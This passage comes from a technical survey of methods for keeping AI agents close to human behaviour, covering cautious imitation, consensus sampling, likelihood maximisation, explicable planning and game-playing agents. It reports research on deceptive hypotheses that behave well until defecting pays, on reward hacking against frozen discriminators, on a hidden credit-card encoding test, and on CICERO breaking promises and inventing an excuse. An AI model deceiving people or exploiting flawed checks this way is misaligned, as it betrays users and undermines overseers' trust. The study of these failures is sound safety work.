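where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The simulation has 17 actions and uses $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. If all the descriptions start with equal weight, the limit is about $2\times10^{50}$, which says nothing about 32,768 steps. Because $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $w$, every extra bit needed to describe the human multiplies the limit by about 16. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest starting with a long period of pure demonstration, which would usually raise the weight of the correct description, and they don't know whether a better limit is possible.

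They also prove that events that are very unlikely when the human acts alone stay unlikely when the imitator works with her. Put simply, if the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as when she acts alone, but these factors multiply over many steps. An event she would never cause stays impossible as long as the correct description remains plausible. For events she would cause only rarely, the general bound is extremely weak. With the simulation's values, it constrains only events whose probability is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$ when she acts alone, so the theorem doesn't explain the simulation's good results.

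The proofs assume that the correct description of the human is one of the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Designers also have to estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and the paper contains no general method for that.

### Objections to the cautious imitator

Michael Cohen introduced the method in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and Christiano asked in the discussion under it how many questions the method would need. Cohen conceded that in the worst case the number is large. If a million wrong hypotheses each make a single wrong prediction, all at different moments, the imitator may need a million answers to eliminate them. He thinks this is unrealistic because an ordinary observation should eliminate at least half of the wrong hypotheses. About 20 answers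 would then be enough.

Christiano worried that the hypotheses remaining after that would contain capable planners, which predict the human correctly until a wrong prediction serves their aims. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if an honest description of the human were 100 bits longer than one of these hypotheses. About $2^{100}$ of them could then rank ahead of the honest description, far too many to eliminate one at a time. Cohen expects the honest description to be shorter, because the planner has to work out both what the human would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it generates that part while running.

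Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a less demanding rule for choices between two actions. Suppose designers know that harmful hypotheses hold at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the starting weight. The imitator acts only if the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it asks. Harmful hypotheses alone therefore cannot decide the outcome. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem of too many questions for an idealised predictor of a person whose behaviour never varies, provided $\varepsilon$ isn't vastly larger than the weight of the correct hypothesis. But he thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon$ is at least $2^{100}$ times as large.

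Evan Hubinger raised a more practical problem: the method needs all the plausible hypotheses, but training a neural network produces something like the single best one. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points, but Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to make highly correlated mistakes. If they all give some probability to an action the human would never take, the lowest of those probabilities isn't zero, and an agent can still amplify it.

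Cohen and colleagues took a similar view in 2024. They called it an open question how to approximate the cautious imitator and knew of no leading language model trained this way. They wrote that a group of networks might be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis. They also accepted that staying close to human behaviour may prevent an agent from performing at the highest level.

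### Requiring several models to agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) presents a related but more practical method. It combines several existing models on the assumption that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The program draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. After $R$ rejections, the program abstains.

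If we treat the three hypotheses at the crossing as three models and set $s=2$ and $R=1$, the program drives dangerously 0.05% of the time and abstains about 10% of the time. With $s=1$, its results match the "lowest" column, except that it abstains instead of asking. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

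In one test, three sources generated images from the same model, and one of them secretly encoded a credit card number in each image. The number was invisible to the eye but detectable from the probabilities. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an unsafe image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check. The two safe sources agreed perfectly because they sampled from the same distribution.

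Separately trained language models may agree very little on long texts. Two harmless models can word the same answer differently, and the overlap between their probabilities can shrink exponentially with length, so the program would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues consider this a crucial limitation and suggest looking for ways to train or steer models towards greater overlap. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) includes a variant that abstains less often. If every candidate fails, it returns one of the best-scoring rejects with probability one half, which can't be safer than abstaining.

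Consensus sampling also has a different purpose from the cautious imitator, since its guarantee is relative to the safest models in the group rather than to a human. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Risk can build up over repeated use, and Kalai and colleagues leave extended interactions for future work. They haven't tested the method as a base policy for an agent that searches for reward.

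Designers could also put the caution into the reward instead of the human model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model to give deliberately low estimates. Language models trained with the ordinary reward model performed much better under a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. An agent trained without the penalty has no human model whose errors it can exploit, but it also lacks the restraint that model would provide if the pessimistic reward model overrates something harmful.

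## Experiments that push human likeness itself to the maximum

An agent that searches for the behaviour that scores highest on human likeness can go wrong without a faulty reward. The most probable plan may be unlike anything people usually do, even when the human model is exact. A strong search also tends to find errors in the model or the discriminator.

### The driver who never checks her mirror

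Suppose a driver checks her mirror with probability 0.1 at each of 20 moments, independently. The most likely sequence has no checks. Its probability is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, which is nine times the probability of any particular sequence with one check. But she averages two checks per drive. About 88% of her drives include at least one check because there are over a million sequences with checks, though each is less likely than the one without.

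A planner that picks the most likely sequence therefore never checks the mirror. The longer the drive, the rarer this would be among real drives. With 200 moments, only one real drive in 1.4 billion would have no checks, but that sequence is still more likely than any other single sequence. Better prediction wouldn't help, because the model in this example is already perfect.

Reverse KL barely reflects the problem. Over 20 moments, the planner is only 2.1 nats from the driver, the lowest value possible for an agent that always follows one fixed sequence. The planner never does anything the driver wouldn't do, but it omits a precaution that is rare at any one moment, though normal over a whole drive. A rule against doing what a person wouldn't do doesn't cover omissions.

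Designers can also choose a point between ordinary sampling and always taking the most likely action, by raising every probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling, where $t$ is called the temperature. At $t=1$ the agent samples as usual, and as $t$ approaches zero it always takes the most likely action. At $t=0.5$ the chance of a mirror check falls from 10% to 1.2%, and 78% of drives include no mirror check.

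### Translations with no words

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from machine translation. A translation model learns from human translations to predict each token from the source sentence and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its token probabilities. Software usually searches for a probable translation with beam search, which extends a few partial translations one token at a time and keeps the most probable ones, but this often misses the most probable complete translation.

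Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that always finds a translation model's most probable output. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the program drops a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. BLEU, in the last column, measures overlap with a human translation, with higher scores being better.

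| Search | Missed the model's top choice | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to a blank translation, and the system had worked well only because its search was too poor to find these blanks.

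Translators don't hand in blank pages, so the model was wrong, but the error may have been small. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% probability to stopping before the first word and 70% to each token of a good translation. A good translation of 20 tokens then has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, which is lower than that of the blank one. Sampling from this model would produce a blank page once in a thousand sentences, while exact search would produce one every time. Long sentences suffered most because each extra token lowers the probability of a good translation, and above 40 tokens almost every top choice was empty.

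A stronger model did better, but its highest-scoring translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Banning very short translations didn't solve the problem, because many of the new highest-scoring translations were only slightly longer than the minimum. On a subset of sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne also gave the search the length of the human translation. Exact search then scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0, so the model ranked translations of the right length fairly well, despite its bias towards short ones. Later work treats the empty translations as typical, and *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes the empty string as commonly the highest-scoring output.

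### Text that repeats itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied the task of continuing a web page from its opening, which is freer than translation because there is no source sentence to follow. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, and compared them with what people had written. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a low value means predictable text.

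| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Likeliest token each time | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.36% |

Better search would not have improved the output of the maximising methods, because beam search already found text to which the model assigned far higher probability than human writing. With 64 or more candidates, the most likely continuation was often to stop immediately, much like the blank translations.

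Holtzman and colleagues found that, for almost every phrase they tried, each repetition made the model more likely to repeat the phrase again. People don't write this way. The researchers suggest that writers avoid stating the obvious, so good text regularly uses words that are hard to predict. They therefore doubted that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective would fix the problem.

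Plain sampling avoided the loops but often produced nonsense. At each step, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they come up too often. Once chosen, a bad token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Nucleus sampling, the method Holtzman and colleagues proposed, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. On a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and plain sampling scored 0.67.

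*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical justification for this kind of cut-off. It proves that discarding every token below some probability can guarantee that the remaining ones are tokens people really might use. A safety researcher wants something close to this from an imitator. But a cut-off also removes rare things that people do for good reason. In the mirror example, a nucleus of 95% leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged, while a nucleus of 90% removes every mirror check.

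### Loops in current models

Both experiments used models that are now very old. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, and that several models trained to follow instructions showed little of it. Looping came back in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The paper argues that the frequent backtracking and rechecking in this working make it easy for a model to fall into a loop.

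The new loops can be harder to detect. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes models that keep returning to the same meaningful argument, which filters for repeated phrases don't catch. The cause is also unsettled. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on the trained network, and argues that nobody has yet compared them across a wide range of independently trained models.

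*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) separates the risk of entering a loop from the probability of staying in it. If a model that has begun to repeat itself continues with probability 0.99 at each step, it has a 61% chance of still repeating 50 steps later. At 0.95, the chance is 8%. Slightly lowering the probability of continuing can therefore prevent most long loops, even if the model starts just as many. Always taking the most likely token makes loops hardest to escape, because the repeated token stays the most likely and, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) observes, the program follows only one candidate text.

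This is weaker evidence about maximising likeness than Stahlberg and Byrne's, because choosing tokens one at a time doesn't find the most likely whole text, and developers have usually trained reasoning models on rewards as well as human writing. But the mirror calculation applies to any predictor of people whose behaviour varies, regardless of the model's age.

### Training against a discriminator that has stopped learning

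A discriminator seems to avoid the likeliest-plan problem, because an agent that never checks its mirror is easy to tell from a driver who does. But the discriminator has to keep learning as the agent changes. Suppose a robot at the road crossing drives normally 97% of the time, slowly 2.9% and dangerously 0.1%, while the operator drives slowly on 9.9% of crossings. A perfect discriminator gives slow driving a 77% probability of being the operator's and normal driving 48%. If engineers freeze the discriminator there and train the robot to maximise its score, the robot will drive slowly on every crossing. The score was correct for the robot's original behaviour, so it is higher for actions that the robot originally took less often than the operator.

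Retraining the discriminator corrects this. If the robot always drives slowly, the new discriminator gives slow driving only a 9% probability of being human, so the reward again favours normal driving.

In practice, a frozen discriminator also misjudges behaviour it has never seen. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept training. Each was used to train a small language model, the student, to write like GPT-5-Chat, so the behaviour to match was a chatbot's and not a person's. In the frozen run, they trained a discriminator on the student's responses, froze it, and used its score as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the student was producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, the researchers saw no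 reward hacking over thousands of steps. However, the symptom they report is length, so they might have missed a subtler drift.

A fixed scorer that isn't a discriminator can fail in the same way. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model scores a student model's responses directly. Before training, the researchers sorted the responses into ten groups by score. For one student, higher-scoring responses were more often correct and closer to the teacher's usual length, and none were severely repetitive. For another student, the pattern was reversed, and training collapsed. Excluding the bad responses from training let that student recover, and starting from a student with cleaner responses avoided the collapse.

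A discriminator retrained only on the student's latest responses can still forget failures that have become rare. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give the example of a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator then trains on refusals, and little in its training keeps its scores for invented facts low, although the student could easily return to inventing them.

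The remedy is to fill half of each discriminator batch with older responses, while the student still trains only on fresh ones. Adding the older responses raised the student's results by 1 to 2 percentage points in comparisons judged by other models. It also made the discriminator more stable. With fresh responses alone, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times during training, meaning that it preferred the student's response to the teacher's more than half the time. With older responses mixed in, this happened once.

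The pool holds only recent responses, and only failures the student has already produced. A disaster too rare to show up in a batch will usually be missing from the pool as well, so retraining protects well against common, visible departures from the target but poorly against rare disasters.

### What people do and what they expect

So far, likeness has meant closeness to what a person would do. Some robotics researchers aim instead for closeness to what an onlooker expects the robot to do, which they call explicable planning. The two can differ a great deal. For example, an operator who knows that a delivery robot brakes badly on wet paving slows it down early, but a pedestrian who doesn't know this expects it to keep its speed.

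In 2017, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, gave the example of a robot told to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds or switch off the lights, but the cheapest plan might be to stand in front of the window. To avoid such plans, the robot needs an estimate of how the human thinks the robot works, which is different from a model of how the human acts. It then chooses the plan $\pi$ that minimises

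$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha\,\text{dist}(\pi, \pi_{\text{expected}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of meeting expectations.

People's expectations can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues asked people to label each action in a plan with the task it seemed to serve, and trained a model to predict the labels. A plan's score is the share of its actions that have a label. They noticed that a robot could raise this score by padding its plan with pointless actions that look sensible. If 6 of a plan's 10 actions have a label, adding 10 more labelled actions raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. They thought this would probably be limited, because people judge an action in context and wouldn't accept endless padding, but the robot would be maximising a learned model of those judgments.

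Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, measure the distance between plans directly, in three ways. The action distance compares the sets of actions $A$ and $B$ in the two plans:

$$1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The causal-link distance applies the same formula to links in which one action makes the next possible. The state-sequence distance applies it to the facts true after each step and averages the results, counting any extra steps in the longer plan as completely different.

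One of their examples shows why a single distance isn't enough. People expect a car changing lanes to put on its indicator and then move across in three stages. A car that moves across first and indicates afterwards performs the same four actions, so its action distance is zero. But if we describe each state by the car's position and whether its indicator is on, the state-sequence distance is 0.75.

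Kulkarni and colleagues asked 20 licensed drivers to rate simulated plans, and fitted a model that predicts the ratings from the three distances. In all 13 new driving problems, people rated the plans chosen with this model as easier to make sense of than the most efficient plans. In seven of the problems, the car had to accept a less efficient plan. In a second test, a delivery robot's most efficient plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on one tray. The expected plan was to make separate trips, which is also safer.

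The likeliest-plan problem also arises in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), which replaces the distance with a probability, so that a plan is more explicable if the human's model is more likely to generate it. A robot that maximised only this probability would never check its mirror, even if every onlooker expected it to check now and then. The paper's planner also counts cost, but if that cost ignored the value of looking, it would make skipping the check score even better.

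### Adding a safety limit

The behaviour people expect can also be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes a robot that has to hand someone a box. The person expects the robot to put it down close to her, beside a cup. This is fine if the cup is empty, but if it is full, the robot might knock it over and cause an electric shock. She can't see from where she is whether the cup is full.

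The weighted sum gives no firm protection here. Suppose the nearby spot carries 50 more in expected damage than a spot further away, and the further spot is at a distance of 1 from what she expects. The robot chooses the dangerous spot whenever $\alpha$ is above 50. Hanni and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a limit:

$$\max_\pi V_{\text{human}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{robot}}(\pi) \ge \delta\,V_{\text{robot}}(\pi^*)$$

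$V_{\text{human}}$ is the total reward that the plan would earn if the world worked as the person believes, and $V_{\text{robot}}$ is the total reward it would earn in the robot's supposedly accurate model. The plan $\pi^*$ is the best one in the robot's model. The designer chooses $\delta$, between 0 and 1. The limit has to hold from every situation the robot might be in.

They tested this on a robot laying a table. The user expected it to put a napkin next to her plate, but a vase of water stood in the way, and the robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin beside the vase. With $\delta=0.85$, the robot drove round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. With $\delta=0.80$, it moved the vase first. In both cases it found a safe way to do what she expected, though this was less efficient than its own best plan. In a simulated walk along a cliff, the person wrongly believed the edge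 was slippery and expected a more cautious route, so the robot kept further from the edge than it needed to.

The demonstrations are small. Even a cliff world of 20 squares has about four billion possible policies, and larger problems needed approximations. Hanni and colleagues also assume that the robot knows both models, and that people expect it to do whatever earns the most reward in the model they believe. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends the approach to robots that learn, and aims to limit risk both during and after training.

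The limit also depends on the robot's own reward. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low return in the robot's model. If the designers left the vase out of the reward, knocking it over doesn't lower the return, and the limit permits it. The return is also an average, so the limit can permit a plan with a small chance of disaster. Suppose the best plan earns 100 and $\delta$ is 0.9. A plan that earns 100 but has a 1% chance of also losing 1,000 averages 90, so the limit permits it.

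## Experiments in board and negotiation games

In board games, researchers can measure how well an agent achieves its goal separately from how closely it plays like people. Game results measure its strength, and researchers can check predictions against the millions of human games recorded on websites. Most agents in these experiments have the form studied in the theorems, maximising a reward with a penalty for departing from a human base policy.

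### Weak imitators and strange champions

Programs that only imitate people predict their moves well but tend to play worse than those people in games that reward planning. Maia is a family of chess programs trained on human games, one for each band of player ratings. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. It copies their habits, including their blunders, but not the calculation that helps them avoid worse ones. The weakest versions of Maia, however, beat the players they copy if they always choose the most likely move, because individual players make different mistakes and the most common move avoids many of them.

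Self-play has the opposite problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to cooperative games, because partners can coordinate in many ways and people use only a few of them. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies of an agent might learn that "red" means "play your newest card", which would confuse a human partner. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, note that the best such programs average 24.61 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but that agents trained this way often do badly with unfamiliar partners.

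### Tree search with a human base policy

Jacob and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches, starting with chess and Go. Programs for these games usually choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many simulated lines of play. At each position in a line, the program tries the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average predicted result after move $a$, $N(a)$ is how many times the search has tried that move, and $N$ is the total for all moves. The second term steers the search towards moves that the base policy $\pi_0$ considers likely, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The program then plays each move with probability $\pi(a) = N(a)/N$.

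With an imitator as the base policy, this familiar procedure already contains a penalty for unhuman play. After many simulations, the expression above is about equal for all the moves that the search keeps trying, so

$$Q(a) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\,\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)} \approx \text{constant}$$

The agent maximises the average result minus $c/\sqrt{N}$ times the forward KL from the base policy to the agent, where $N$ is the number of simulations. A larger $c$ keeps the agent closer to human play, and more simulations let it move further from it.

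The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human move, with 50 simulations per move.

| Players predicted | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

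Adding a little search made the program stronger and better at predicting people. With some settings, it won more than 90% of games against the imitator alone and still predicted human moves more accurately than the imitator did. This is probably because good players search too, so an imitator without search predicts blunders that they would notice and avoid. A weaker penalty gave the best predictions for stronger chess players, which fits this explanation. When the penalty was too weak, the program predicted moves less accurately than the imitator.

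### Simultaneous moves and piKL-hedge

This kind of search doesn't work for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers before the First World War. Players write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Units can support another player's units, so players need allies even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages and have to signal through their moves.

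The best orders depend on what the other six players are ordering at that moment. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, therefore works out policies for everyone together. Each player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{0,i})$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\pi_{0,i}$ is an imitator's prediction for that player. This time the penalty is reverse KL. Jacob and colleagues chose it because it made the analysis easier and say that the direction hasn't mattered much for their purposes. On each turn, the program does the following:

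1. The imitator proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each player draws one set from its current policy.
3. A value network trained on human games estimates how each of a player's options would have done against the other players' draws. The program updates the option's average score, $Q^t(a)$.
4. Each player's policy changes to

$$\pi^{t+1}(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^t(a) + \beta\ln\pi_0(a)}{\kappa_t + \beta}\right)$$

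5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the agent plays the average of its policies over all the rounds.

The number $\kappa_t$ smooths the early rounds and shrinks towards zero. The rule then becomes $\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$, the KL-regularised optimum from the theorems.

A hypothetical example shows how the penalty weight affects a choice about an ally. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an even split among seven players gives each about 0.14.

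| Orders | People | Average score | Agent, $\beta=0.1$ | Agent, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the ally | 70% | 0.14 | 70% | 3% |
| Hold position | 25% | 0.12 | 21% | 0.2% |
| Attack the ally | 5% | 0.20 | 9% | 96% |

In the real experiments, the agent with $\beta=0.1$ predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitator. With $\beta=0.001$ it predicted people less well, but it still beat unpenalised search by about 6% in accuracy and 5% in score. A small penalty for departing from human play seems to have made the agent stronger, probably because it coordinated better with human-like opponents. Two agents trained by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. Unlike in chess and Go, penalised search didn't clearly predict people better than imitation alone.

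Jacob and colleagues prove that the earlier limit of $1/\beta$ nats for rewards between 0 and 1 also applies here once the search has run long enough. With $\beta=0.001$, the limit is 1,000 nats on a single turn, which permits almost anything. The list of candidates may have restrained the agent more, because a set of orders to which the imitator assigns an extremely low probability will rarely be among the 30 options, however well it would score.

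### Diplodocus

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended piKL by drawing the penalty weight at random for each player in each round, which they found worked better than a fixed weight. One interpretation is that some players follow habit while others calculate carefully, and nobody knows which type an opponent is.

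A mixture of weights also predicts large mistakes more often than a single weight does. Suppose people choose each of two moves equally often, and one move is worse by 0.1. A player with $\beta=0.1$ chooses the worse move 27% of the time, and one with $\beta=0.01$ almost never does, so an even mixture chooses it 13% of the time. A single weight of about 0.054 gives the same 13%. But if the move is worse by 0.5 instead, the mixture predicts it about once in 300 turns, and the single weight about once in 11,000.

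To train the agent, Bakhtin and colleagues had copies of it play all seven powers, running this procedure on every turn. One network learned to estimate the value of positions under the resulting play, and another learned to propose good orders. The human base policy stayed fixed throughout. Programs trained without the penalty gradually drifted away from human play, including one that had started as an imitator of human players.

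Two versions of the Diplodocus agent played in a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and all the players were anonymous. The other two programs were BRBot, which had learned to play against programs that only imitated human players, and DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data. The ranking includes only the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games.

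| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between DORA and the other programs is more convincing. DORA had reached superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy, yet it scored slightly less than an even share when it played with people.

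Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program had played. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert rated Diplodocus-Low's overall strength as "Exceptional" and another rated it as "Very weak".

Diplodocus was much less restrained than the human-like players it modelled. While planning, it assumed that players had weights between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the opening turn it chose its own orders with a weight of 0.0001. At that weight, an expected gain of only 0.001 makes an option 22,000 times as likely relative to the alternative. Its candidate orders also came from the network trained by self-play, not directly from the imitator. Much of the benefit of human data therefore came from predicting other players. This is good evidence that the approach is promising for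 cooperation, but much weaker evidence that a penalty keeps a strong agent from doing harm.

### CICERO and the question of honesty

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages between turns. CICERO, which Meta announced in 2022, combined a planner from the piKL family with a language model that wrote messages to fit its planned moves. It played 40 games in an online league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports that CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played multiple games. Because these games tested only the complete system, they don't show how much of its success came from staying close to human play.

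A dispute followed about whether CICERO deceived people. *AI Deception* (2023) gives examples from its games. In one, CICERO made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. In another, it attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement with that country's player. When a player asked where it had been after an absence, its answer mentioned a girlfriend, an excuse that may be true when a person gives it but is false when a program copies it.

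Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games to measure how often players broke promises and persuaded each other. In each game, two to four people played against copies of CICERO, knowing that some opponents were programs. Software compared the promises in messages with the orders that followed. It also counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move they had not originally planned.

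| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| People to CICERO | 1.2% | not recorded | 8.6% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although software that looked for broken commitments found fewer by CICERO. Neither measure is reliable. In a check, only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed vaguer betrayals, such as abandoning an alliance. Players missed most lies too, spotting only five of the 45 messages that other people had marked as lies when sending them.

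CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it was only about half as good as people at persuading human players. Its messages may not have mattered much to its success. In games among copies of CICERO, playing France instead of Russia added about 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful form of communication added about 0.2.

The two papers are compatible, because CICERO could have told serious lies in particular games and still broken fewer promises than people do. They disagree partly about what counts as deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment even if the player changed plans and failed to mention it, whereas *AI Deception* stresses promises that were false from the start.

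An agent can make human-like moves and still be dishonest. Suppose people promise to leave a border alone on half of their turns, leave it alone on half of their turns, and nearly always keep their promises. An agent that chose its messages and moves independently of each other could match both frequencies and still break half of its promises. A measure of human likeness has to compare messages and moves together to detect this. Even an agent that matched people perfectly would lie as they do in a game that rewards betrayal.

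### Human-like play since Diplodocus

Newer programs use search mainly to predict people better. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that learned its moves, its estimates of who is winning and its thinking times from human games. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. Without search, it predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for Maia. In an online study with 2,412 players, the playing strength of the version with adaptive search differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average. With a gap of that size, the stronger player scores about 57% of the available game points.

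*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) completely separates the human model from the search. The program starts with the move probabilities of Maia-3, a model from *Chessformer* (2026) that imitates human play. A conventional chess engine evaluates the 16 most likely moves, and a small network learns to adjust the probabilities to predict the human move. In fast games by players rated above 3000, prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. A version trained without the engine's evaluations barely improved on Maia-3, so the gain came from search, not extra data.

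The benefit of search depended heavily on whose moves the program was predicting. For players rated below 2800, search reduced the prediction loss by less than 1%. In Go, it improved predictions of professionals' moves from both 2014–15 and 2025, but not of amateurs' moves. The earlier professionals played before they could study strong Go programs, so memorised computer moves are unlikely to explain the result. Designers who want a human base policy therefore have to decide which humans it should resemble, and may need to add search to imitate the strongest players.

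Carlson also found that official computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the website's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the positions in the unfiltered samples above 3000. After Carlson removed these accounts, only 105 human players remained in the test at that level. An imitator trained on the unfiltered games would have learned largely from machines, and an agent held close to it would have inherited their style.

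For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues trained imitators on more than 100,000 two-player games and about 46,500 three-player games. They then improved the imitators by self-play with a forward KL penalty, a method similar to the one Cornelisse and colleagues used for simulated cars. The resulting players were stronger than the imitators and kept their human conventions. Other researchers can test their agents with these players in place of human partners, but only through a server, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the players' quirks. A high score shows only that an agent works well with a model of people.

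### A correct score and a limited loss

The rules of chess, Go and Diplomacy define exactly what counts as winning, so these experiments don't test the main safety reason for a penalty, which is that the reward might be wrong. The value networks make errors, but the researchers could check their agents against real results and choose the penalty weight that worked best. Designers with a faulty proxy reward can't do this, and if they judged agents by the proxy alone, they would tend to choose a penalty that was too weak.

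The worst that can happen in a game is a loss, so neither average score nor accuracy at predicting human moves reflects the very rare mistakes that matter most for safety.

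## Experiments in driving

A driving agent can make rare, serious mistakes of a kind that doesn't occur in board games. Almost all experiments so far have used simulators, where researchers can count crashes without anyone getting hurt.

### Adding a goal to a model of expert driving

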